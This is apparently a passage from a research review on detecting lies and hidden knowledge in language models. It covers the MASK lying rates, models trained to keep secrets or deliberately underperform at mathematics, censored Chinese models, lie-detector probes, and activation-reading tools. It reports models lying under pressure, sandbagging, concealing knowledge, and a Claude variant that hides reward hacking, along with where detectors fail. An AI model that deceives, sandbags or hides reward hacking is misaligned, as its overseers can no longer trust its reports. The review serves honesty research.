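Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten leading models they listed, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more often (0.60). When the researchers removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time.

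All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, MASK results have been reported for only a few of the frontier models released since then, so the relation between scale and honesty may no longer hold.

MASK mostly tests stored facts and excludes lies of omission by design. Its honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. This is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could score 73.4% even though no model gave a clearly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. If MASK included questions about squares modulo *N*, a model that lacked the factors of *N* and a model that concealed them could both say "I don't know" with and without pressure. MASK would record "no belief" for both and count neither as lying.

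### Abstaining when there is no answer

Other benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when it should. AbstentionBench, one of the largest, mixes ordinary questions with questions that nobody could answer as written, for instance because they leave out a premise. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests a model that has learned to follow a stated reward for saying "I don't know" on a sample of 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. AbstentionBench classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so it has no category for questions that have an answer the model cannot reach.

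*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests systems that work with images as well as text, confirms findings from 2025 that training a model to reason makes it worse at abstaining and that making it larger has almost no effect.

A model can also abstain correctly but give a wrong explanation. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore distinguishes a model that declines and names the information that is actually missing from one that declines but asks for something irrelevant. This check is useful for questions with a missing premise, but it would not expose concealment about squares, since a model that has the factors of *N* could name them as the missing information just as easily as one that doesn't.

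Systems that abstain usually do so when the model seems uncertain about its answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that this measure alone is not enough. It sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions, and shows that avoiding the third group requires a different signal from avoiding the second. Wrong answers about facts a model cannot work out would fall in the second group, but so would wrong answers about facts it forgot and problems it could have solved with more effort.

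*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that current benchmarks for refusal are limited to questions no model can answer. For example, no model can correctly give the current time in Park Forest Village without access to a clock, so a benchmark can safely reward every refusal. The paper describes scoring responses as an open problem for benchmark design when the right response depends on what a particular model can do.

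A model may also represent uncertainty internally that its stated confidence does not reflect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which a model's internal activity contained a signal of uncertainty that was missing from its written confidence. In one, by Miao and Ungar, the internal pattern associated with written confidence was almost unrelated to the one associated with being correct. An overconfident number is therefore weak evidence that a model has no better estimate.

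### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can be surer of what a model knows if they train the knowledge into it. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models that made systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes could still often recover the correct answer from the models' internal activity. Newer models even deny having knowledge that they visibly use.

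Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models that withhold what they know. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding, and refuses to reveal it. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. The word and the gender are stored facts, but the model has to compute the instruction by decoding it.

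A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. It did best when the researchers began the audited model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message. With either method, the auditor correctly guessed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Both methods did poorly on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

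Methods that read a model's internal activity helped less when someone asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using its secret, so its activity during the refusal may contain no trace of the secret. Likewise, if a model stored the factors of *N* but answered "I don't know" without using them, its activity might not reveal them.

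The researchers also ran the internal methods on the original models, before the secret training. As expected, the output did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. In an earlier draft, the internal methods looked unrealistically strong on the secret word because training on little besides the secret had biased the model's activity toward it. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. A planted secret can thus be easier to find than one a model acquired in ordinary training.

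### Models that censor what they know

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that their developers, rather than researchers running an experiment, had trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have stored at least some of the facts.

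The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions about censored subjects and selected 100 that Qwen3-32B answered especially inaccurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. Ten ordinary responses per question from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking conveyed 26% of these facts. After the model was trained further on general examples of honesty, ten responses per question conveyed 73%. The training examples did not mention the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the model itself.

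The model had therefore stored at least 73% of the facts. The experiment does not show whether the model lacked the other 27% or was still concealing them, even though the researchers had the full list of answers.

Some methods seem to have worked by disrupting the habit of concealment rather than by encouraging honesty. Training on ordinary chat data and adding 16 earlier questions and answers on other subjects to the prompt both raised truthfulness. Having the model write the user's next message, which had worked well on planted secrets, made the censored models less truthful. The best methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method eliminated false answers.

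The censored models were surprisingly good at recognizing their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model its own response but presented it as another model's work, the model could classify the response as true or false almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini. This is good evidence that the models did not answer falsely out of ignorance. The test works because it gives the model a definite claim to judge. As a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog points out, lie detectors score only what a model asserts, and much concealment involves no false assertion.

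### Lie detectors and the problem of belief

A model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying when it says so, because it may have come to believe the claim or learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Even without such training, Llama 3.3 70B, a popular starting point for these models, falsely confessed to things like hidden goals on 17–27% of questions, according to Cooney, Africa and Irving's online summary, also titled *Did you lie?*.

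Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models, based on two versions of Qwen, that mention their hidden behavior in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One type does badly on mathematics problems in English but normally on those in other languages. To check that the beliefs were more than a reflex, they set new tasks that depend on them indirectly. For example, a model with a secret belief about the user's gender had to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on that gender. The models that underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

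The table compares three detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they were trained to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
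| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the reply still gave a lie a higher score than an honest reply about three times in four, but it was nearly useless as a yes-or-no test. The researchers had set its cutoff on ordinary conversations, and that cutoff no longer fell between the lies and the honest replies.

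A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may be useful alongside other methods.

These lies concern facts the models have stored about themselves or their users. Even with the models that underperform at mathematics, the detectors only had to classify the models' denials that they underperform, not determine whether a model could have solved a given problem.

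### Turning internal activity into text

A newer approach trains one language model to describe what is happening inside another. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built models that take in another model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, and answer questions about them. An oracle could name the secret word of a model that had one. But it is hard to tell where an oracle's answers come from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text alone. Further training may also give oracles blind spots for particular concepts, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies using models with secret words.

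Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions with known answers. One model turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces

E[‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²],

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires a description to be true or even readable, so the researchers started from models that had practiced summarizing text.

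In one of their cases, the model could compute the answer. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude truthfully answered 491 but did not mention that the calculator had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own result, and a separate method of tracing the calculation supported this.

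In another case, researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent with access to the descriptions could trace this behavior to the model's knowledge of the flaws without seeing any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible.

The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several points in a text. Such themes and claims may be enough to suggest that a model is concealing something, but not to prove it.

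### How known answers make these tests easier

In all of the planted-secret experiments, the researchers knew that there was a secret and told the auditor what kind it was. An auditor choosing between "male" and "female" has a much easier task than one that does not know whether a model is hiding anything. When the auditor fails in these experiments, the researchers know that the method failed, whereas in a real audit the model might have nothing to reveal.

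Knowing the answer also influences which method researchers choose. Descriptions of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 revealed the root cause when they were taken from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had already located a relevant feature. Descriptions from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but not what connected them. An auditor without that earlier research could have picked the later layer and missed the root cause.

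A judge model can also use its own knowledge to estimate what the suspect model knows. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, which reviews a lie-detection contest, describes this as one of the judge's strengths. It works for the capital of France, but not for a fact that only the suspect can compute. Probes don't need the judge's knowledge, but all five in that review gave reversed signals on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

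To prove that a test model is lying, researchers need some way to detect the lie. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore build only test models whose lies are detectable in at least one setting.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known answer to check against when they studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 privately suspected that it was being tested. Instead, they changed the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion, for example by rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests. As predicted, the descriptions mentioned testing more often when the suspicion should have been stronger and less often when it should have been weaker, even when Claude's own words almost never mentioned it. But the researchers warn that if 20% of conversations produce such a description, that does not mean Claude thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

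None of these experiments tests questions that have a true answer the model cannot compute. The questions about political opinions and those with missing premises have no true answer to conceal, and the model has access to all the planted secrets. Researchers could test the missing case by asking two models whether a number is a square modulo *N*. They would give only one model the factors of *N* and train both to say "I don't know". Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, the model without the factors really would not know, because it could not feasibly compute the answer.

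One practical obstacle is that the first model would have to be able to use the factors it had stored. For a number the size of RSA-2048, the test for squares takes about a thousand successive squarings of 309-digit numbers. A model that could not do this calculation would have no answers to conceal, even though it had the factors. It could use a code tool, but then the tester could find the factors in the tool's records.
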